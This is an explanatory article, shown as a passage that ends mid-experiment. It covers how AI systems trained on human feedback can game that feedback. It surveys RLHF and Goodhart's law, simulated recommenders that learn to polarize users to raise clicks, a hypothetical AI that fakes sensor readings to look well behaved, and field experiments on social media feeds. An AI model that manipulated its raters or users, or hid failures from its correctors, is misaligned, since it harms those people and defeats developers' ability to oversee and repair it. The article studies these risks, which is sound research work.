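# Human feedback as a target of the AI systems it is meant to correct

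## How a corrected system can come to influence its correctors

Human feedback is the information people give to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or to its developers, about how well the system is doing. It includes scores from paid raters, clicks on the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer, users' decisions to keep or drop a product, complaints to the company, and auditors' findings. Developers use it to adjust systems before and after release. A good deal of hope about AI safety also rests on the expectation that people will notice and complain if a system drifts away from what they want, and that developers will then repair it.

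A system rewarded for approval can gain it by influencing the people who give it. For example, a user of a tax advice chatbot might give three stars to a correct answer that says she owes money, and five to a warm, confident answer that is wrong. After months of warm answers, she may also come to expect reassurance and rate anything else lower. A developer who retunes the chatbot on her ratings will push it further toward reassurance, and will see satisfaction rise.

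An optimizer is any process that searches for higher scores, such as a training algorithm or a company choosing between versions of a product. A corrector is a person or body whose judgements the developer uses to fix the system, such as a user, a paid rater, a tester or a regulator. The feedback channel is the whole path from corrector to optimizer: the corrector, what they see, the rating they give, and how that rating is recorded.

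### Proxies, Goodhart's law and RLHF

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for something people want but cannot easily measure. The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. Some proxies measure only part of what matters, while others measure something different that is merely correlated with the goal. Human approval looks like the second kind, since people usually approve of good work. Neth warns that such correlations are fragile and may vanish once someone optimizes hard for the proxy.

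That warning is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as overoptimization, in which people optimize a useful metric until optimizing it further is useless or harmful. In an example from the AI Safety Book, the authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and people cut off the tails while the number of rats grew. The bounty hunters made the tail count misleading but didn't change what the officials wanted, and anyone who looked at the rats could see that the scheme had failed.

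Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model to give answers people approve of. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to build an automatic scorer, then adjust the language model in many small steps towards answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how much the model can exploit the scorer's mistakes. They can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the process.

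The automatic scorer is called a reward model. In the usual formulation, it assigns each answer x a number r(x), and the developer fits those numbers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means about 73 per cent of choices should go to A. The numbers are fitted only to the choices, so A gets the same score whether raters prefer it because it is true or because it sounds confident. Neth cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing against a simplified reward model produced the Goodhart pattern, with the proxy score continuing to rise while the true score rose and then fell.

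### The case for continual repair

In many arguments for catastrophe, people write down a proxy once and never revise it while a powerful optimizer pursues it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze that case and what changes when people keep revising the proxy.

In their model, a human can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which the human values, but the robot gets a proxy that depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are finite, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best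 possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and every minimum is zero, the state that maximizes the proxy has about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

The general theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, whatever route the robot takes. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmeasured attribute has a low enough minimum value.

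Neth thinks these conditions are both too broad and too narrow. In his example, a person values happiness x and beauty y equally, limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimizing the proxy leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This is a loss for someone who started at 3 and 3, whose total falls from 6 to 4.25, but a small gain for someone who started at 2 and 2, whose total rises from 4 to 4.25. The theorem also excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail when there is such a limit. Neth's replacement condition is more plausible. Under it, optimizing the proxy ends badly if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and any world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one.

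So a fixed proxy is dangerous under fairly ordinary assumptions. But, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe, people revise objectives constantly in practice. In the second half of their paper the human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either hands over a new proxy or switches the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, since the robot might wreck an unmeasured attribute for a trivial gain, and the safest move is then to switch it off at once. The guarantee of improvement needs more:

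- The robot is efficient, in that it lowers an unmeasured attribute only to put the freed resources into measured ones.
- The proxy always contains the J attributes that matter most to the human at the margin, given the current state.
- The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between inspections.

Each round then raises true utility, until the leading J + 1 attributes matter equally. If the robot can also hold every unlisted attribute constant and the human picks the most and least important attributes each time, the process converges on the best feasible state.

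Much engineering has worked this way, though less neatly. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimization problems, once had a computer plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he abandoned the plans and ate a sensible diet. The bad plans did no harm because Dantzig could read them and they could not change what he was willing to eat.

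In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) makes the optimists' case, though she writes more about the size of the errors than about the cycle of correcting them. She argues that human values differ from one another, so a future run by a system somewhat off target may be no worse than one run by other people. More training data shrinks the error, she adds, and programs that learn to draw faces seldom leave out the nose. She cannot think of a slight difference in values that would be a disaster. Corporations also pursue goals that do not match the public's, and in her view organized people have so far been able to control the trouble they cause.

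Small errors in a proxy reward can have severe effects in at least one constructed case. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can wait at an intermediate state or go on to a goal worth a large reward M, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives just one-twentieth of M for being at the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever. The example shows that small errors are not always harmless, but it depends on extreme settings and doesn't show how often they cause harm. It also doesn't show that such errors are hard to correct, since an observer would soon notice an agent that never moves.

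In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), who helped develop RLHF, worries that the repair process itself could fail. He argues that trial and error can find the message that gets Bob to vote for Alice, but cannot in the same way help Bob work out whether he should. As optimization grows more powerful, progress on goals that people can measure soon outpaces progress on goals they cannot. For a while people cope by spotting failures, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Then repair becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, so people hand it over to trial and error as well, and the repair process starts optimizing for something easy to measure. In one of his examples, which directly involves feedback, police forces that optimize for fewer complaints and a stronger sense of security end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

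This forecast gives no dates or rates, and its author's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a reply to the post, Carl Shulman doubted that the slow decline would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and would largely reverse things like manipulation by click-maximizing feeds. If they had lost the power to do so, he thought, they would go on to lose nearly everything. His first scenario is the argument for continual repair, and it assumes that people still recognize the manipulation and still mind it.

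### The objection, premise by premise

1. Correction runs through people. What reaches the optimizer is what they rate, choose, report or complain about.
2. A system's outputs can change people: what they believe, what they expect, how they judge, what they want.
3. Training and product selection reinforce whatever raises ratings, including outputs that raise them by changing people.
4. Developers repair the proxy with later ratings from the same people.

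If all four hold, a system can drift from what people originally wanted while every round of correction appears to show that it hasn't.

The first premise has exceptions. For example, a system can't change whether a program passes its tests by charming people, although people still choose the tests. How far the second premise holds is an important empirical question. The third requires the change in a person to affect a rating that the optimizer receives. A daily user gives the system much more opportunity for this than a contractor who compares two answers from a stranger's conversation and never uses the system again. The fourth premise is the one a developer is most able to make false, by taking feedback from someone the system has not influenced.

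The objection challenges two assumptions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that are unrelated to incompleteness. The model assumes that the human sees the true state of the world at each inspection and judges it by a utility function that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do mention a related danger, that the robot might hinder the human's ability to adjust the proxy, and they leave the communication channel between human and robot to later research. Neth considers a more modest repair, in which people need only know whether things are getting better or worse, and stop when things get worse. He says even this is hard, because effects come late and have many causes. If the outputs also influence people's sense of better and worse, people may never see a reason to stop.

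### Three ways to score higher

A system can get a better rating by doing better work, by misleading the rater about how good the work is, or by changing the rater so that the same work gets a higher mark. Misleading and changing people often go together, but showing the rater everything relevant about the answer distinguishes them. A misled rater will then take back the high mark, while a rater whose standards or wants have changed will let it stand.

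*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online discussion, describes an extreme case of misleading the observer. In theory, a system trained to look well behaved to an observer with limited knowledge does best by removing anyone who might interfere and faking the sensor readings to show them alive and happy. The commenter who makes this argument adds that it feels more like the expected answer than an obvious truth. In the comments under his own post, paulfchristiano gives a reason to doubt it. He argues that most routes to corrupted sensors pass through clumsy intermediate stages, which a weaker AI could recognize and the developers could penalize. He expects this defence to fail eventually, but late.

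It is less clear that the defence covers attempts to change the rater. A half-finished attempt to make a rater fonder of agreement is harder to recognise than a half-finished attempt to corrupt a camera, because it looks like a pleasant conversation. The rater is best placed to report it, but may not do so after enjoying the conversation.

A system can come to influence its correctors without intending to. The training set-up creates an influence incentive if behaviour that changes the corrector scores higher. The system has the ability to influence if it can produce such behaviour, and the intent if it represents the change in the person as something to bring about. A con artist on a fixed salary, for example, has the ability but no incentive. A rule that promotes whichever headline drew the most clicks has an incentive to change readers, though it has nothing that one could call intent.

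Intent still affects how far the behaviour spreads. Grace imagines a system made of a vast number of reflexes, each linking a situation to a response, that reliably brings about some result without seeking strange new ways to achieve it. A chatbot of this kind would flatter people only in situations where training had rewarded it. A system that planned to win people over could find methods that had never been rewarded.

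The pressure acts in two loops, one of which is model training. During a single run of RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed, so the language model's outputs in that run can't change the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. The language model can still exploit whatever fooled or pleased those people when they made the comparisons. Changes in people affect training when the developer collects and trains on new ratings from users who have been using the model for some time, or when a long conversation shifts a user's mood before they rate it at the end.

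The other loop is the choice between product versions. A company gives version A to one group of users and version B to another, compares ratings or return visits after some weeks, and keeps the winner. This loop has fewer and coarser steps than training, but each lasts long enough for users to form habits. If version B makes people more dependent on it, that dependence counts in its favour. This can happen without any intent on the part of the model or anyone at the company. Recommender systems have been selected this way for years, and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company soon withdrew, went through both loops.

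### A rating that rises while quality falls

Repair can miss the problem, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a rating is the sum of the work's quality by the rater's original standards and the shift the system has caused in the rater.

| | Quality | Rater shift | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Quality has dropped by one point and the rating has gone up by two. Suppose the developer's old proxy scored quality exactly. It predicts 5 for the new outputs, while users give them 8. The gap of 3 is the rater shift, and it is visible in the data. But the developer would naturally take this gap to mean that the proxy is out of date and undervalues something users like. So the developer refits the proxy to the new ratings, it predicts 8, and the gap disappears, along with the only evidence of the rater shift.

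The same sum limits the damage. If the optimizer keeps only changes that do not lower the rating, quality can never fall by more than the shift has risen. A system that can barely influence people therefore has to do decent work to keep its score. The limit protects very little when the system can influence people a lot and doing so is easier than doing the work well.

"Quality" is hard to define here. Someone who spends a year learning to enjoy difficult music will rate it higher at the end, and few would call the increase an error. The formula doesn't distinguish a cultivated taste like this from a manufactured dependence, and the difference can't be identified from ratings alone.

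Ratings from someone else can, however, reveal that a shift has occurred. A rater who has never used the system has a shift of 0 and gives the new version a 5, compared with the 6 that the old one earned. This works for changes that build up in a person over time. If the three extra points come from a misleading answer, a newcomer who reads the same answer is just as likely to give it an 8, so the developer needs a rater who knows more about the subject.

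## Simulated recommenders that learn to change what users want

The best-known version of this worry concerns social media feeds. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers an algorithm that chooses items to maximize the chance of a click. He argues that it does better by changing what people like than by simply showing them what they already like, because it is easier to find items that predictable people will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. According to *Social media*, an article in the trade publication Computing, he made the same argument in his BBC Reith Lectures, where he described the user's mind as the environment that the algorithm learns to modify.

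For Russell to be right about a real platform, its feed must be able to change what people want, people who have changed must click more, and the algorithm must learn this by trial and error. Simulations assume the first two conditions and test the third. A researcher writes rules for how simulated users respond to what they see, trains an ordinary algorithm on their clicks, and looks at what it ends up recommending. This can show whether an algorithm rewarded only for clicks would learn to change what users want without being programmed to. Showing that a real feed changes anyone takes field experiments.

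### One click or many

Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, meaning they optimize only the response to the next item. Companies such as YouTube and Meta have also worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a long sequence of actions.

Suppose a music service scores each track by how much a listener enjoys it. At first she gives pop 2 points and jazz 1. After three jazz tracks her taste changes, and she then gives jazz 4 and pop 1. Over four tracks, playing only jazz earns 7 points and playing only pop earns 8. Over five tracks the totals are 11 and 10, and over ten they are 31 and 20. A myopic service, which looks only one track ahead, will always play pop. One that looks ten tracks ahead will play jazz, because the higher scores later outweigh the three low ones at the start. The myopic service might still change her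 taste by accident, but it has no incentive to.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible sets of tastes and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the best long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best without it, changing the person's tastes becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

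Short horizons also have problems, which weakens the apparent case for keeping systems short-sighted. Clickbait wins a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a short-sighted feed will show it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

It is also hard to ensure that a system is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when some behaviour would raise performance but the algorithm learns as if it would not. They asked whether changing the training method while keeping the reward the same could reveal a hidden incentive.

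In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an algorithm plays a game against its own past choices, cooperating or defecting in each round. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An algorithm trained only on the current round's reward should therefore always defect, and on its own it did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many copies of the algorithm learn in parallel and the worst-performing fifth are periodically replaced with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the algorithms often ended up cooperating. A copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it collects the extra point, scores well and gets copied. Q-learning, a common method that was also set to ignore future rewards, kept cooperating in three of five runs even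 without an outer loop, because its successive choices were correlated and it credited cooperation with points that came from the round before.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing users an article on some topic raises their interest in that topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender tries to predict which article each user will click. With the outer loop, its predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop produced more drift when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues stress that they wrote the drift into the environment; their finding is that the outer loop increased it.

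The proposed remedy, context swapping, repeatedly moves each algorithm to a different copy of the environment, so that if an algorithm changes its users, the later benefit goes to the algorithm that replaces it. This worked well in the small tests but not on the toy news site.

A company's choice between product versions is also an outer loop, although Krueger and colleagues did not study it. This choice can favour a feed that has made its users easier to please, even if no part of the feed is optimised for anything beyond the next click.

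### A feed that polarizes first and satisfies later

On Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, any recommendation raises interest in its topic, so users' interests change whatever the recommender does. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the algorithm a harder problem, where it must show users things they dislike before it can benefit.

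Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows connect a system's decisions to the things those decisions affect and, eventually, to its reward. In the simplest diagram of a news feed, a recommendation affects the user's record of clicks, and the record determines the reward. They argue that the diagram also needs a variable for the user's actual interests, which the system can't see. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

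Adding interests gives the system a second way to earn reward, because a recommendation can change the user's interests, which affect later clicks. The designers want the system to earn reward by choosing good articles for the user as she is, but they have no easy way to stop it from also earning reward by changing her interests. A system will use this second route only if some available change raises the expected reward and training finds it. Kasirzadeh and Evans count a trained system as exploiting the route, regardless of intent, if in at least one situation it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect interests.

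Most solutions from research on systems that tamper with their own reward function do not transfer to this problem, because in a news feed the rule that turns clicks into reward never changes. One that might transfer is to model the user's tastes at the start and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts. But a user who then became interested in politics on her own would still get a feed based on her old tastes. Another proposal, path-specific objectives, tries to exclude clicks gained by changing the user's tastes from what the system optimizes.

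In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets one point per click. There are five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users.

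The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got mostly left-wing articles in the second quarter and right-wing articles in the second half. Centrists, who cannot become polarized in the simulation, got mostly centrist articles. The strategy also generalized to types of user absent from training.

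A rough calculation shows why starting with right-wing articles can increase total clicks. The strongly left-wing user would click on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing articles. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance of clicking on each left-wing one to 0.75. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks on average and the 22 left-wing articles after them would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

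The trained recommender did not have a large advantage over other strategies in the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude recommender, which earned a similar total by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. They find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarizing strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. However, about three of the crude recommender's ten random articles would come from the side the user opposes, so it also polarizes users somewhat and benefits from doing so. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender would lose by not polarizing anyone.

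The simulation makes strong assumptions about how people change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based its polarization rule on field research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. In the simulation, this became an effect that grows, on average, with every article. Simulated users never get bored, become more moderate or close the app after seven articles they dislike. Under those rules, we would expect an optimizer that looks 30 steps ahead to find the strategy. Still, the algorithm learned from clicks alone which users it could polarize and in which direction, without any information about polarization or access to users' interests.

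It is also somewhat unclear what changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and their simulation represents all of these as a probability of clicking. A real person might click more on partisan articles even though what they want hasn't changed.

For his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built another simulator based on the same polarization research and trained recommenders with rewards meant to encourage them to manipulate users. He says he is not trying to prove that this happens now, or even that current methods make it possible.

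### A penalty for moving people off course

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way for companies to predict, before releasing a new feed, how it would change what users want. The method uses records that platforms already have of what they showed people and what people chose.

A neural network learns to estimate a user's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the test of each estimate is whether it predicts the user's next choice. The network can also simulate the effect of a new feed. The feed picks some items, the network simulates the user's choice, that choice is added to the history, and the process repeats. The method assumes a known rule for how preferences turn into choices. In tests, the estimates were almost as good when the assumed rule was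 somewhat wrong.

To judge which changes are bad, Carroll and colleagues define two "safe shifts" that they are prepared to trust, and treat large departures from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur if users saw random items, which stands in for how people would develop without a recommender. They then score each item a user chooses by the user's current preferences, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have had after seeing random items. An ordinary recommender maximizes only the first score. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of all three, so it gains little from making people love things they would have disliked before.

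The table gives the average totals when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

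Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone's preferences into the same small region. Users ended up choosing things that had roughly no value by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left users' preferences much closer to where they started. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, which a company might not consider slight.

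The penalized recommender was trained to raise these scores, so its better results on them are unsurprising. The results are more useful for recommenders trained only on the neural network's imitation of users, as a real company's would probably have to be. When Carroll and colleagues tested these on the original simulated users, the penalty raised the score based on users' initial preferences from −1.24 to 5.61 and reduced engagement by about 14 per cent. The network's estimates for the unpenalized recommenders were too high, but still lower than its estimates for the penalized ones.

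This simulation has Russell's premise built into it. Preferences are points on a circle, and users at certain points choose less randomly, so a feed can get more engagement out of them. Users also drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a recommender trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that not all real settings will be like this. The simulation is good evidence that the penalty can work when recommenders would otherwise manipulate users, but it provides little evidence of how often they would.

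The random feed is also a questionable standard. If most of a platform's catalogue is designed to make people angry, a random feed will make them angrier, and the method will count that shift as safe.

### Which self should judge

Like ratings, a penalty of this kind can't distinguish a cultivated taste from a manufactured one. If the scores were the same, it would discourage the music service from introducing its listener to jazz as much as from leading her to enjoy outrage.

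Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should maximize when the person it serves can change. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one reward function, R. They replace R with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state" and includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can affect both the world and θ. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. If one course of action is best under every θ the person could reach, the designer can choose it. Otherwise, the designer has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do so.

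The table applies them to the listener over ten tracks, assuming that she would have kept listening to pop without the service.

| Objective | Who scores each track | What the service plays |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The listener as she is at that moment | Jazz |
| Final reward | The listener as she is at the end | Jazz |
| Initial reward | The listener as she was at the start | Pop |
| Natural shifts reward | The listener as she would have become without the service | Pop |
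| Constrained real-time reward | The listener at that moment, provided the service does not alter how her tastes develop | Pop |
| Myopic reward | The listener at that moment, with later tracks ignored | Pop |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of the listener the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her, none of whom may do worse than without the service | Pop |

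Replacing "jazz" with "outrage" throughout this example changes none of the numbers, so each objective still gives the same result. A recommender that maximizes real-time or final reward would lead her to outrage just as it would to jazz, and the objectives that protect her from outrage also keep her from jazz. Privileged reward can treat the two cases differently, but only because the designer has already decided which listener is right. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI system that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. They keep the mathematics and change the story, and in some versions the influence seems desirable.

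The cautious objectives aren't reliably safe either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximizes reward as judged by his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is. Initial reward can also lock people into their earlier preferences. If the conspiracy theorist already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, and later begins to doubt them, the best policy by those initial preferences is to restore his belief. Myopic reward still allows clickbait. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, guarantees that no version of the person does worse than without the system, but in many cases the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

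These examples show that each objective fails in some cases, but not that it fails often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about practice, since people manage to help friends and students whose wants are changing, even without a theory of whether to serve their earlier or later wants.

They also suggest which objectives current methods roughly resemble. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning on clicks are close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard RLHF can look like final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Training a reward model once and then optimizing long conversations against it comes closer to initial reward.

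Regularly updating the reward model does not avoid the choice because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone who is locked in may ask to stay that way.

The difference between jazz and outrage is probably how the change came about and whether the listener would have agreed to it. She might well have asked for help getting into jazz, but few people ask to be made angrier. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism cannot directly express people's preferences about how they themselves change, and think that adding these might capture autonomy better. A developer would then have to ask people early on how they want to be influenced, because a system could change those preferences too.

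## Field experiments on whether feed algorithms durably change users

A feed algorithm can change what its users see, what they click on, what they believe or feel, and what they want later. Debates about social media often fail to distinguish these four outcomes, although any of them can change without the others. If a feed offers more videos about gun control, people will watch more of them even if they don't care more about guns than before. They may also become angrier at the other party without wanting to watch another such video.

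The simulated recommenders got extra clicks by changing what users wanted, so the fourth outcome matters most here, but it is also the hardest to measure. Field experiments have mostly measured the first three, over periods from under half an hour to three months.

### Changing Facebook during an election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, a group of academics arranged with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run experiments on consenting users. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

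In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 23,377 adult Facebook users into two groups. For three months, one group kept its usual feed, while Facebook ranked content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the other group's feeds.

This greatly changed what people saw. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7 per cent of the posts seen by the first group and 36.2 per cent of those seen by the second. The posts that replaced them came more often from sources with no clear leaning than from sources on the other side.

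People with the altered feed engaged with fewer like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer. But they were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they did see, and less likely to engage with each post from the other side. Perhaps they still preferred posts they agreed with after three months of seeing fewer of them, or perhaps only the most appealing like-minded posts still ranked high enough for them to see.

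Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found that they hardly changed. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations (s.d.), a unit based on how much people typically differ from one another. The researchers could rule out any effect larger than 0.12 s.d. in either direction. A shift of 0.12 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

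Andrew Guess and colleagues ran a second experiment, which gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. A third experiment removed reshared posts, and Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, reports that this did not change political attitudes either.

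Critics later objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, during the study. The objection is strongest against the experiment that compared a newest-first feed with Meta's algorithm as it ran at the time. If the emergency changes made the algorithm unusually mild, the experiment would understate the effect of the ordinary algorithm. The objection matters less for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because Meta's algorithm ranked both groups' feeds, which differed only in their treatment of like-minded sources. A milder feed may still have left less for that treatment to improve.

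Nyhan and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lack of effect. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical Facebook user saw, and people are hard to persuade during a bitter election. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that reducing it may not undo the effects of adding it.

### Recommendations on YouTube

Russell's argument implies that a recommender would lead people towards more extreme material. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this on YouTube with programs that logged in and watched videos.

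The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of US desktop users, 93 of them from people whose news came mostly from far-right channels. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos as the real person, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

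For centrist viewers, the four bots watched similar videos. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing history. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations resembled a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90.

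This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, as it was in early 2023, did not push viewers towards the extremes. It is weaker evidence about whether the recommender changes people, because bots have no beliefs or preferences for it to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between the real viewers and the bots to the viewers' own preferences, but the experiment can't show where those preferences came from. The viewers' histories date from 2021 and 2022, so earlier recommendations could have shaped their preferences, including recommendations from before YouTube overhauled its algorithm in 2019.

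Other platforms may also behave differently. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes a similar audit, which also measured only what the platform showed. Bots on TikTok received recommendations that leaned Republican.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested people instead of bots. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, participants saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. Depending on the participant, either two or three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video. Participants spent an average of about 23 minutes on the site.

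The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share among conservatives by 12 points. However, people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because they were offered a different mix of videos. The clicks are therefore no evidence that anyone's preferences had changed.

Liu and colleagues measured policy attitudes immediately afterwards, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted recommendations mostly had no detectable effect. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues also found that moderates moved slightly towards the side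 of their opening video when the later recommendations were slanted the same way, so the method could detect persuasion.

In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

Twenty-three minutes is long for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But twenty-three minutes is still very short compared with the years many people spend on YouTube, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer use. They also surveyed people straight after the videos, so they can't say whether the few shifts they found lasted.

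### Hostile posts and feelings about the other party

The experiments on Facebook and YouTube mostly varied which political side a post or video came from. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) instead varied how hostile the posts were.

In a field experiment in the summer of 2024, during a US election campaign, participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on X, formerly Twitter, as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension left the feeds alone for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and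 added extra flagged posts for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. In total, 1,256 people completed the experiment.

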